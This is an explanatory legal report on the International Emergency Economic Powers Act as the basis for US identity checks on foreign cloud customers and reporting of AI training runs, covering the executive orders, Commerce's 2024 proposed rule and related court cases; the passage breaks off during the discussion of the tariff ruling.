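# The International Emergency Economic Powers Act as authority for US controls on AI compute and cloud access

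## What the emergency powers law allows and how it came to cover cloud computing

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a 1977 United States law that lets the president control economic dealings with foreign countries and their nationals during a declared national emergency. It is the main legal basis for American sanctions. Since 2021, Donald Trump and Joe Biden have each also invoked it to find out which foreigners rent computers from American cloud companies and, in Biden's case, which of them use those computers to train large AI models.

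Training a large AI model takes a great deal of processing power, which people in AI policy call "compute". Most of it comes from specialised AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, installed in data centers. Developers who cannot buy the chips can often rent time on them, usually through infrastructure as a service (IaaS). In this kind of cloud computing, the provider owns and maintains the machines, while the customer rents processing, storage or networking and chooses what software to run. The main government agency involved is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls on dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses.

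*The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a history written for the Congressional Research Service, traces IEEPA to the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress passed in 1917 to control commerce with wartime enemies. In the 1930s Congress extended that act to emergencies declared in peacetime, and presidents went on to use it for Cold War sanctions. Congressional committees later discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than forty years. Congress responded by passing the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which sets how a president declares, renews and ends an emergency, and then IEEPA, which was supposed to narrow the president's economic powers. Some of the scholars cited in the history think the narrowing failed and that IEEPA has become as open-ended as the 1917 act. Others regard it as a quick way for presidents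 to do what Congress wants, and Congress has told presidents many times to impose sanctions under it.

### From threat to binding rule

Under section 1701 of title 50, in the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, a president can use IEEPA only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come "in whole or substantial part" from outside the country. The president decides whether a threat meets these conditions, and no agency has to investigate or make findings first. But the president can use the powers only to deal with the threat named in the declaration, and a new threat needs a new declaration. This matters a good deal for AI because no president based the cloud orders on an emergency about AI.

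The National Emergencies Act, as printed in the United States Code (2009), requires a president who declares a national emergency to send the proclamation to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The act does not define "national emergency", as the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, notes in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

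The president usually declares the emergency in an executive order, a signed directive to federal agencies that also sets out the planned response to the threat. Later orders can add measures under the same declaration. IEEPA requires the president to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and to report immediately afterwards, explaining why the threat qualifies, which powers the order uses and which countries it affects. The president must then report again at least every six months. These requirements do not give Congress a veto. When Trump signed the first cloud order, for example, the White House (2021) wrote to the Speaker of the House and the President of the Senate to inform them that he had already issued it.

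Presidents leave the detailed rules to an agency. In the first cloud order, Trump authorised the Secretary of Commerce to use "all powers granted to the President by IEEPA" that the task might need, and let the Secretary delegate the work to other officials in the department, which is how it reached BIS. Trump also required the department to publish draft rules for public comment. Until a final rule takes effect, such an instruction binds the department but imposes no duty on cloud companies.

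The civil penalty for violating a rule issued under IEEPA is up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A person who violates a rule willfully risks a fine of up to $1 million and up to twenty years in prison. A cloud provider cannot be held liable in court for closing an account or handing over a customer's details if it did so in good faith because an IEEPA rule required it.

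### The power itself

Most of a president's powers under IEEPA come from one long sentence, section 1702(a)(1)(B). It is easier to follow in three parts, illustrated here with a foreign customer renting a server from an American company.

| Part of the sentence | What it contains | The rented server |
|---|---|---|
| The verbs | Investigate, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent, prohibit; also block while an investigation is under way | Commerce demands an identity check, attaches conditions to the account or forbids it |
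| The dealings | Acquiring, holding, withholding, using, transferring, withdrawing, transporting, importing or exporting property; dealing in it; exercising rights over it; transactions involving it | The customer uses the provider's machines under a contract |
| The foreign interest | A foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest" in the property | The customer is foreign and holds rights under the contract |

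The person or the property must also fall under United States jurisdiction, which an American cloud provider plainly does.

IEEPA states the president's powers over transactions in nine verbs, by the Supreme Court's count in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which held that the law does not authorise tariffs. The powers range from investigating a transaction to banning it, so a president can choose a measure as mild as a reporting duty. The requirement of a foreign interest limits these powers most. If an American company rents servers to an American customer and no foreigner has an interest in the deal, the president cannot regulate it under this provision, however dangerous the software on those servers is.

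One neighbouring paragraph of the law covers foreign exchange, bank transfers and the movement of currency and securities. Another lets the president confiscate foreign property, but only when the United States is fighting a war or has been attacked. In an ordinary emergency, the president can freeze property or forbid its use but cannot take ownership of it.

The clause on records may matter as much to cloud customers as the nine verbs that give the president power over transactions. Under section 1702(a)(2), the president may require "any person" to keep a full record of a covered transaction and to supply complete information about it under oath, whether the transaction is finished, in progress or still to come. The president may also demand related contracts, letters and account books. A customer identification program (often called "know your customer") is a provider's written procedure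 for establishing and recording who its customers are, which is close to what the clause describes.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president regulate or prohibit personal communications that transfer nothing of value, most humanitarian donations, information and informational materials, or ordinary travel transactions.

### Renewing and ending an emergency

An emergency ends automatically on its anniversary unless the president renews it within the 90 days before that date, as Trump restated in a message to the Senate reproduced in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). To renew it, the president only has to publish a notice and send a copy to Congress, which does not have to vote.

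Presidents rarely miss the annual deadline for renewing an emergency. The one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 is still in effect. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists its latest renewal as November 2025. According to the same list, a second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House issued the renewal late. Casey and colleagues report that IEEPA emergencies usually last nearly a decade and that some experts consider the annual renewal a formality.

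Ending a national emergency against the president's wishes is much harder than Congress intended in 1976. The act passed that year let Congress terminate an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. After the Supreme Court found that method unconstitutional, Congress substituted a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Until 2023, Congress had never attempted to terminate an emergency that invoked IEEPA. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency by joint resolution in April 2023, but that declaration did not involve IEEPA, and Biden signed the resolution.

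Emergencies accumulate because they are easy to renew and hard to terminate. LawAI cites a now outdated count in which IEEPA was "the sole or primary statute" in 65 of the 71 emergencies declared since 1976. In January 2024, Casey and colleagues counted 69 emergencies invoking IEEPA, 39 of them in force. In their September 2025 update, they counted 77, with 46 in force.

The targets have changed too. Early emergencies concerned foreign states, while later ones also named terrorists, drug traffickers and hackers. From 1983 onwards, presidents also repeatedly declared emergencies that targeted no foreign adversary, simply to keep export control regulations in force. The Brennan Center lists the latest of these, from 2001, as still active. Presidents had therefore already used IEEPA to maintain technology controls before cloud computing emerged.

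### The orders behind the cloud rule

The cloud orders rest on a national emergency that Barack Obama declared in Executive Order (EO) 13694 of 1 April 2015. He described the threat as the growing number and severity of malicious cyber activities that people outside the United States carry out or direct. The order imposed a conventional sanction, blocking the property of those responsible. The first order to address cloud providers followed almost six years later.

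On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, Trump signed EO 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021). According to the order, foreign hackers rented American servers, attacked from them, then moved to other servers and destroyed the evidence before officials could obtain records through legal process. Foreign resellers, which buy American cloud capacity and sell it on, made the hackers even harder to trace. In a statement that day, O'Brien (2021), Trump's national security adviser, called the problem a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

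Trump gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders. Providers would have to keep each customer's name, address, national identification number, email address and telephone number; the means of payment, including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet; and the IP addresses from which the customer used or administered the account, with the date and time of each access. The Secretary could exempt a provider, or a type of account, that followed good security practice.

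The order also provides for "special measures" that go well beyond record-keeping. If the Secretary finds that a foreign country has a significant number of people who sell or obtain American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, Commerce may restrict or ban accounts for foreigners located there. It may also restrict or ban the accounts of an individual foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary must weigh the competitive disadvantage to American providers and the harm to legitimate business. No measure can take effect until 180 days after the final identification rules.

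The order's definitions determine which products and customers it covers. An IaaS product is one on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined", including free trials, virtual servers and whole physical machines rented to a single customer. A subscription to a finished application seems to fall outside the definition. A "United States person" includes anyone located in the United States, whatever their nationality, so a foreign citizen who opens an account from an address in California is not a foreign person under the order. The term also includes American companies' foreign branches.

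EO 13984 contains nothing about AI. Biden added AI provisions on 30 October 2023 in EO 14110, a long order on AI policy. Two of its paragraphs, sections 4.2(c) and 4.2(d), relied on IEEPA. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule that followed from the two orders, summarizes both sections.

In section 4.2(c) Biden told Commerce to propose a reporting duty. An American provider would have to notify the department whenever a foreign customer did business with it to train a large AI model that might help someone carry out "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Each notice would identify the customer and disclose the training run. The Secretary would decide which technical features brought a model under the requirement and update that list as the technology changed.

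IEEPA powers may only address the declared threat, which explains the seemingly clumsy wording about cyber activity. Obama had declared an emergency over hacking from abroad, so the AI models covered had to be ones that might help with hacking. LawAI notes that the reports would also make it harder for foreign developers to get around export controls on AI chips by renting the same chips through the cloud. That is a sensible aim, but it is not the emergency Obama declared, and a rule with no other justification would have a weaker legal basis without a new declaration.

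A foreign company that resells American cloud capacity may be beyond the reach of American regulators, so Biden's order sought to regulate resellers through their American providers. Under section 4.2(c), a provider would have to bar a foreign reseller from offering its services unless the reseller reported every such training run to the provider, which would pass the reports to Commerce. Under section 4.2(d), the provider would also have to ensure that its foreign resellers verified their customers' identities.

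In section 4.2, Biden also required American companies building the most capable AI models to report on their training, security and safety tests. According to LawAI, he based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industry and national defense. IEEPA would have been hard to apply to a company training its own model in the United States with no foreign party involved. LawAI notes that the use of the Defense Production Act drew considerably more criticism than the use of IEEPA.

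The 2015 emergency is still in force. On 24 March 2026, Trump renewed it for a year beyond 1 April 2026. His Federal Register notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), lists EO 13984 among the measures taken under the emergency and marks only EO 14110 as revoked. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. The Brennan Center's list, which runs to 24 June 2026, also shows no revocation of EO 13984. On that evidence, the instruction to identify foreign cloud customers still stands, but the instruction to report their AI training runs and the added duties for resellers have been revoked.

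## The proposed rule on identifying foreign cloud customers

In EO 13984, Trump gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose a rule, but the department took three years. In September 2021 it asked the public how it should carry out the order, and received 21 comments. It published the proposed rule in the Federal Register on 29 January 2024, three months after Biden's AI order, so the draft covered both orders. The public had until 29 April to comment.

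To see how the proposed rule would work, suppose a software company in Brazil wants to rent servers from an American provider. Its Brazilian founder owns 60 percent, an investor in Portugal owns 30 percent, and employees own the rest.

### Which services the rule covers

The proposed rule applies only to an "IaaS product", which Commerce, following Trump's order, defined as a service that supplies computing resources on which the customer can run software that is not predefined. A rented server clearly qualifies, whether the customer configures it alone or the provider helps manage it.

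In its commentary on the proposed rule, Commerce also included content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors, and proxy services, which relay a customer's internet traffic. It included domain name resolution, which turns a web address into a machine's numerical address, but left out domain name registration because a registrar supplies no computing resources.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud, web hosting and domain name companies, objected that the commentary contradicted the definition, because customers of a content delivery network cannot run their own software on it. If storing a customer's material were enough, the coalition argued, the rule would cover blogging platforms and online photo albums. The commentary does fit the definition badly, and Commerce had invited comments on which services belonged in the definition.

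### Opening an account

Before opening the account, the provider would have to determine whether the customer is foreign. Under the draft, it would collect basic details from every applicant but verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is a person who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25 percent of it. In the example, the founder and the Portuguese investor are beneficial owners, but an employee with 2 percent is not. The rule would also cover an American company with a foreign owner holding at least 25 percent.

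The provider would record most of the details listed in Trump's order, along with the country under whose law the company exists and the places from which it will use the servers. Commerce dropped the national identification number in response to public comments, concluding that checking such numbers would be too burdensome and unnecessary for establishing identity.

Each provider could design a customer identification program to suit its own size, products and risks, as several commenters had asked in 2021. The provider could check documents, use other methods or do both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The program would also need rules for failed checks, covering when to refuse an account, when to allow restricted use while checks continue, and when to close the account.

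The coalition complained that this flexibility left providers unsure how to comply. The draft requires "reasonable due diligence" on any customer who claims to be American, but does not specify what evidence is enough to show it. A cautious provider facing large fines might well demand identity documents from every customer.

The provider would have to keep its evidence for at least two years after the Brazilian company closed the account or last used it. The provider would hold these files itself, and law enforcement could request them. Each year, the provider would send Commerce a certification that described its methods, gave the number of its customers, listed its foreign resellers and detailed any foreign accounts it had failed to verify. Commerce could also require the provider to hand over a copy of its written program within ten days of a request. The department expected to give providers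 a year to comply after publishing a final rule.

### Buying through a foreign reseller

If the Brazilian company instead goes to a reseller in Chile that buys its capacity from the American provider, the provider may never learn who the customer is. Commerce therefore proposed that the provider could supply the reseller only if the reseller ran a customer identification program to the same standards. The provider would also have to certify the reseller's program to Commerce every year.

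If the provider received evidence that the reseller was not checking its customers, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, the provider would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

The proposed rule counts American resellers as providers, although they could adopt the program of the company whose capacity they sell. It excludes foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Commenters had asked for this exclusion, arguing that Trump's order did not extend to services that subsidiaries offer abroad.

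### A training run that triggers a report

If the Brazilian company used its rented machines to train a large AI model, the provider would have to report this to Commerce within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report to its American provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. "Knowledge" includes awareness that such training is highly probable, and a provider could not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding finding out.

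Commerce gave several examples. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits. The company must report if it has reason to believe the developer will use the credits to train a model of the relevant kind. In another, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, and its duty to report begins when it learns partway through that the model will be more capable than planned.

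The draft regulation, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), requires a report to include the customer's identity, payment details and IP addresses. The provider must also estimate the number of computing operations in the training run, give its start and end dates, and name the main type of AI chip. The report must describe how the trained model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) will be protected from theft, and disclose any unauthorised access to weights or source code in the previous four years.

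The rule would require reports only for large models that might help an attacker, for instance to find software vulnerabilities, trick people into giving up passwords or control hacked machines remotely. Almost any capable language model could help with at least one of these tasks, so the rule's scope depends on the technical conditions that define a large model. The draft did not set those conditions, which Commerce planned to publish later and revise as the technology changed.

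Biden's order supplied an interim test. It covered a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) on a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The machines had to be in a single data center, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. At full speed, the time such a cluster needs to reach the threshold is:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

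Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of it the same run would take about 29 days. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, so the cluster would need about 100,000 of them.

A training run had to be reported only if it met both conditions. If the Brazilian company used 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold, on a cluster half as fast as the test required, the run would take about 46 days at full speed and need no report. A developer could therefore have avoided a report by using a slower cluster for longer.

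As training methods become more efficient, developers need fewer operations to build an equally capable model, so a foreign developer could eventually train a powerful model on American servers without reaching the fixed number of operations in the interim test. Commerce could have lowered that number, since the draft let it revise the conditions.

The coalition objected to Commerce's plan to issue these conditions as "interpretive rules", which do not require public comment. It argued that the public should have a chance to comment because the conditions would decide which companies had a legal duty to report. It also said that infrastructure providers cannot see what customers run on their machines. A provider might know that the Brazilian company had rented thousands of AI chips but not whether it was training a model or running a finished one. The coalition wanted providers to be able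 to rely on a customer's declaration.

### When Commerce could block access

Most of the proposed rule would only require providers to collect information. The Brazilian company would not have to pause its training run when the run is reported, or get Commerce's approval to continue. A customer could lose its account because of the identity checks, but only if the provider cannot establish who the customer is.

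Commerce could use the two "special measures" from Trump's order even against customers whose identity is known. If Commerce applied the country measure to Brazil because enough people there were misusing American cloud services, a Brazilian software company could lose its servers without having done anything wrong. The measure against a particular foreign person or company requires a pattern of misuse by that customer. A large training run is not grounds for a restriction under either measure.

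Commerce would have to consider, when judging a country, how much malicious activity comes from it and whether it has a treaty with the United States on sharing evidence. The department would publish its reasons in an unclassified determination, which would expire after 365 days unless the department extended it. The draft is inconsistent about when a measure would begin. According to the commentary, the determination would take effect 30 days after publication, but the regulation would give providers at least 180 days before they must act on it.

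A provider could also ask Commerce for an exemption from the identity checks if it ran an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", a system for spotting and responding to warning signs such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. Commerce would consult the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence before deciding. It would look more favourably on providers that helped police investigations or joined an industry group for sharing threat data. An exempt provider would still have to report AI training runs, and Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time.

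Some commenters in 2021 opposed any exemptions, while others wanted a way to avoid the cost of compliance. The coalition thought the deterrence program could be more burdensome than the checks it replaced, partly because a provider looking for suspicious identity documents would first have to collect them.

### What the checks would cost

Commerce estimated that verifying one customer would take an employee 20 minutes. According to the coalition, the department put the cost at $39. The coalition compared these estimates with a 2022 survey of banks by Fenergo, which sells compliance software. In that survey, a customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days.

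The difference in cost per check matters because the rule could require so many checks. Commerce assumed that the rule would cover between 25 and 1,837 companies, each with 100 to 1,000 new accounts to check every year. At the upper end, that is about 1.8 million checks a year, which would cost about $72 million at $39 each, $920 million at $500 each, or more than $8 billion at $4,500 each. Commerce estimated that the entire rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year.

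The bank figures are a poor guide to the cost of checking an ordinary cloud customer. A review that takes at least a month is presumably much more thorough than a passport check, and the coalition itself argued elsewhere in its comments that nobody had shown bank rules to be a useful comparison. But Commerce's figures probably leave out a good deal, because they count the working hours of managers and lawyers but not the cost of new software or outside verification services. Commerce allowed two weeks of a manager's time to develop a program, while one coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million.

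The number of companies is just as uncertain. Commerce's upper figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the census, although the department thought most of them did not resell cloud services. The coalition pointed to a different census category, which covers hosting and data processing and includes more than 17,000 businesses.

### Whether the checks would work

Commerce mainly argued that verified records would give investigators a starting point when an attacker abandons a rented server. The department admitted that it lacked the data to put a value on this benefit, but said attacks on infrastructure used across the economy were costly enough to justify the rule. It refused to exempt small providers as a group, saying attackers could use unregulated access through even a small company to strike the entire network.

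In December 2022, the White House asked the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of industry executives, to study how foreign attackers abuse American infrastructure. The committee was more sceptical of the identity checks in Trump's order, concluding in *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) that they "would be unlikely to decrease" such abuse.

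The experts who briefed the committee said that the most capable hackers, including those working for foreign governments, can pose as Americans using American addresses, telephone numbers and internet connections. They said others could buy stolen identities or hack an honest customer's server. Checking new customers also does not stop a hacker who takes over an old account, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a strong criminal market in stolen cloud accounts, many of them dormant.

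Several of the experts also feared side effects. Attackers might move to foreign providers that do not cooperate with American investigators, and law-abiding customers might switch to Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. European governments might see the checks as a new form of American surveillance. Commerce replied briefly that European privacy law either did not protect the information in question or exempted its collection.

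NSTAC's conclusion should be treated with some caution because it rests on briefings, and the committee acknowledged that it had seen no rigorous study of the alternatives. Some government officials told the committee that standardised records would help them monitor threats. The industry also had a stake in the conclusion, and executives from Amazon, a major cloud provider, and Broadcom chaired the subcommittee responsible, according to a summary of the committee's May meeting (NSTAC, 2023). Evasion is a strong objection to the claim that checks would keep skilled attackers out, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that they would leave useful evidence about careless attackers. Industry representatives doubted that claim too.

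NSTAC saw some role for the order, but recommended that the government first develop best practices against abuse and then base any rule on them. The exemption for deterrence programs is partly consistent with that recommendation, but Commerce proposed it alongside the identity checks rather than before them.

### After the AI order was revoked

Trump revoked EO 14110 in January 2025, nearly nine months after the comment period closed. The revocation did not automatically withdraw the proposed rule, but it removed the instructions that two of the rule's main parts were based on.

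| Part of the draft | Effect on access | Order behind it | Since the revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on a provider's own foreign customers | An unverified customer can lose its account | EO 13984 | Still has a basis |
| Checks by foreign resellers | A reseller that does not comply loses its supply | EO 14110 | Has lost its specific basis |
| Reports on AI training | None for the customer; a reseller that does not report loses its supply | EO 14110 | Has lost its basis |
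| Special measures | Commerce can restrict or ban accounts | EO 13984 | Still has a basis |

The exemption from checks on a provider's own customers also still has a basis in EO 13984. The position of resellers is less clear than the table suggests. Trump's order directs Commerce to cover any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee" of American cloud services. A reseller's customer could be called a sub-lessee, so Commerce might use those words to justify some checks on resellers' customers.

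IEEPA and EO 13984, which the draft formally lists among its legal authorities, would not justify the reports on AI training. IEEPA gives its powers to the president, and Commerce can use only those that the president delegates. In EO 13984, Trump delegated them for identifying customers and restricting abusive accounts, not for monitoring AI development. The revocation of EO 14110 therefore matters even though the draft's list omits that order. The coalition disputes Commerce's authority under IEEPA even for some of the identity checks.

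Commerce appears to have neither finalised nor formally withdrawn the rule. AGORA lists it as proposed, based on a copy from March 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, its contribution to the federal regulatory agenda for fiscal year 2026, lists three main actions for BIS: new export controls to carry out the administration's AI plan, a process for copper tariffs, and looser export controls on drones. The cloud rule is not among them. Because the statement covers only priorities, the omission shows that the rule is not urgent but does not show that the department has abandoned it.

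The draft therefore imposes no duty on providers. If Commerce finalised only the parts that clearly rest on EO 13984, the Brazilian company would have to prove its identity to an American provider, but nobody would have to tell Commerce about its training run. The company might also avoid the identity check by buying through the reseller in Chile. NSTAC's briefers warned of this gap in 2023, noting that the abuser is often a customer of a foreign reseller. Biden's order briefly offered a way to close it.

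## Legal limits: foreign interest, information and the meaning of "regulate"

If Commerce finished the cloud rule, a provider could ask a court to strike it down for going beyond IEEPA. The government would then have to argue that a foreigner has an interest in the transactions it wants to control, that IEEPA does not exempt those transactions as information or personal communication, and that the control counts as "regulating" or falls under one of the law's other verbs. A tougher measure, such as a ban on renting AI chips to customers in one country, would face the same tests. No court appears to have applied these tests to compute. The closest guidance comes from cases about phone apps, cryptocurrency software and tariffs.

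### Who has a foreign interest

A foreign company's contract to rent a server should satisfy IEEPA's foreign-interest requirement on almost any reading. But the Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued in its 2024 comments that a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them. The rule would therefore regulate dealings between Americans, over which IEEPA gives the president no power.

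The coalition quoted *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, a 1981 Supreme Court case that arose from the Iran hostage crisis. The president had suspended Americans' legal claims against Iran, and the Court held that IEEPA's text did not authorise this because the claims were not "in themselves" transactions involving Iranian property. If an American's claim against a foreign government falls outside IEEPA, an American's contract with an American cloud company would seem to as well. The Court upheld the suspension on other grounds, including the president's own constitutional powers, but in 2026 it described that decision as "exceedingly narrow", so the decision would not give Commerce much help.

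The government's best reply is that the duty concerns foreign accounts, and that a provider questions Americans only to identify which customers are foreign. Banks similarly screen everyone's payments to catch those of a sanctioned person. IEEPA also lets the president "investigate" transactions with a foreign interest, which requires some way of identifying them.

That reply works well for a simple question about nationality, but less well for the basic details that the draft rule would have providers collect from every applicant. IEEPA's clause on records does not clearly authorize collecting those details, because the records must concern a transaction that the president has power over.

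Commerce could reduce the problem by adopting a safe harbor that the coalition proposed. For larger commercial services, a provider could treat customers as American if they signed up from an American IP address, gave an American billing address or certified that they were American. Most Americans would then avoid the checks, which would make the rule easier to defend in court, but hackers who pose as Americans would avoid them too.

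The draft also covers American companies with a large foreign shareholder. For these companies, Commerce would have to argue that the shareholder has an interest in the company's cloud contract. The words "any interest" are broad enough to make this argument plausible, though a shareholder does not normally own a company's contracts.

When an American-owned developer trains a model on an American provider's servers, later foreign sales do not bring the training run within IEEPA. If the developer sold access to customers in France, the president could regulate those sales, but the sales would not give the customers an interest in the earlier training run. Using chips made in Taiwan does not bring the run within IEEPA either, if the manufacturer kept no rights in them after the sale.

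Freely published model weights may not be "property" at all. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments hard to trace. The Treasury had sanctioned it under IEEPA after North Korean hackers laundered money through it. Part of the service consisted of programs on a blockchain that nobody, including their creators, could change, remove or stop others from using. The court held that the Treasury could not block these programs because nobody could own them, so they were not property.

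Published weights resemble those programs in that the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. But a developer usually releases weights under a license and may keep legal rights in them, and a website can take down its copy, so a court could reasonably treat the weights as property. The court would still have to find a foreign interest in them. When an American developer posts weights for anyone to download, a foreigner arguably acquires an interest only by downloading a copy, so the president's power over publishing is doubtful. A foreign interest is easier to find in weights from a Chinese developer, but the government would then have to explain why the weights are not exempt information.

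### Information and personal communications

IEEPA has exempted personal communications since 1977. Congress added an exception for "information or informational materials" in 1988, after the government seized magazines and books from embargoed countries. In 1994 it added CD-ROMs to the list of examples and made the exception apply "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The president may not regulate exempt communications or materials "directly or indirectly", so the scope of these limits depends largely on how broadly "indirectly" is read.

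Courts had to decide this in 2020, when Trump used IEEPA against two Chinese-owned apps, the video service TikTok and the messaging service WeChat. Commerce prohibited American companies from distributing the apps in their stores, hosting them or carrying their traffic, but it did not forbid anyone to post a video or send a message. The cases are unusually relevant to the cloud rule because Commerce later included some of the same kinds of services in it.

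A federal judge in Pennsylvania blocked the TikTok measures on 30 October 2020, in *Marland v. Trump*. She found that they would intrude on an "IEEPA-free zone", a phrase Jeydel and Egan (2021) took for the title of *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* The measures would have stopped more than 100 million American users from exchanging videos with each other and with over 600 million users abroad, an effect she considered "in no way tangential".

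In December 2020, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reached the same result in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* by looking at the government's purpose. On this reading, a measure indirectly regulates information if controlling information is one of its goals, even when it operates on something else, such as a hosting contract. If the measure has another goal and only incidentally makes communication harder, the president may impose it. The court drew on an earlier case about a businessman who wanted to visit Cuba to buy political posters. The travel restrictions in that case were lawful because their purpose was to deprive Cuba of hard currency, even though they made it harder to import posters.

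The judge determined the purpose of the TikTok measures from the official documents behind them, which cited the threats of China obtaining Americans' data and of Chinese propaganda reaching Americans. Government lawyers argued that the measures concerned only business transactions, but the judge relied on the goals stated in the documents.

The government also argued that TikTok messages fell outside the exception for personal communications because they were valuable to TikTok. The judge rejected this, pointing out that telephone calls are also valuable to telephone companies, yet Congress had plainly meant to protect them. The test is whether the people communicating transfer something of value to each other.

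The WeChat case is weaker evidence for these exceptions than its outcome suggests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2020) blocked the WeChat measures because they raised serious First Amendment questions. Many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app. The judge could not conclude that the users were likely to win their IEEPA argument about personal communications. A control on compute could therefore comply with IEEPA and still be blocked under the First Amendment if it shut down a means of communication.

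All of these rulings were preliminary, and trial courts do not bind one another. The government appealed the TikTok rulings, but Biden withdrew the orders in 2021 before any appeals court ruled. Congress passed a law specific to TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

#### Renting processors

Processing time is not information in any ordinary sense, since renting a server is closer to renting a machine, although the customer sends data to it and receives results. The coalition argues that identity checks regulate information indirectly, because they raise the cost of providing foreigners with services such as proxies. That argument would probably fail under either TikTok ruling, because the checks are meant to trace hackers and a customer who passes them can send whatever it likes. Even the judge in *Marland* accepted that some burdens on information are too slight to count.

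A country-wide ban is riskier. If Commerce closed every account in a country because of hacking, a newspaper there could lose the American servers that host its website. A judge might object to the ban if the test were its effects rather than its purpose.

A ban on training could also be challenged under the purpose test. Suppose a president declared that the goal was to keep Chinese companies from obtaining powerful models. If a model counts as information, a challenger could argue that the ban indirectly regulates information by cutting off the machines needed to make it. The government might answer with a Treasury regulation under which the exception does not cover materials that do not yet exist, or services that help to create them. An untrained model fits that description well. But the TikTok judge thought the regulation went too far because it allowed such controls regardless of their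 purpose.

#### Sending weights abroad

A ban on sending model weights to foreigners would target the weights themselves, so the government could not call the effect incidental and would have to argue that weights are not "information". Weights are numbers in a file, which easily fits the phrase "regardless of format". But most of the examples in IEEPA, such as films, posters and photographs, are things people look at, read or listen to, whereas weights are part of a working program. The examples also include CD-ROMs, which can hold software, and this makes the distinction less clear.

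The exception does not protect certain exports that the government controls under export law, including those it controls to promote nonproliferation or antiterrorism policies. This limit refers to sections of an export statute that Congress replaced in 2018, so lawyers could dispute how it applies to current controls. If it applies, the president could use IEEPA against exports of model weights that export control law already covers, but IEEPA would then be useful mainly as a second layer of control.

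#### Answering a foreign user's prompts

When someone in Brazil asks an American chatbot a question, the company sends back text or images. This looks more like exporting information than renting out a server does, and IEEPA's exception for informational materials covers commercial exports as well as free ones. A president who banned such answers because of their content would be in much the same position as Trump was with TikTok. The case is less clear when the software carries out a task, such as operating another computer, because the user is then paying for more than information.

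The exception for personal communications fits less well. Unlike a telephone company, which carries a conversation between two other people, an AI company supplies one side of the conversation and may charge for it, so a paying subscriber transfers something of value to the other party. It is also uncertain whether a conversation with software is "personal".

### What counts as regulating

In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country, relying on the power it gives the president to "regulate" imports. Small businesses and twelve states sued. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

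Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, accepted that "regulate" is a broad word but said people do not usually understand it to include taxing. The government could not point to any other federal statute in which it does. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, regulates trading in securities but cannot tax it. Roberts also compared "regulate" with the other eight verbs in IEEPA's list, all of which let the president restrict or direct foreign dealings but not raise revenue. Finally, IEEPA covers exports as well as imports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. If "regulate" included taxing, that part of IEEPA would be unconstitutional.

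Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought this ordinary reading was enough to decide the case. She multiplied the nine verbs by the eleven kinds of dealing that follow them, such as "use" and "transfer", to get 99 powers. A tariff would be the only one of these that raised money, while a quota or a quarantine would fit among them because it restricts a transaction.

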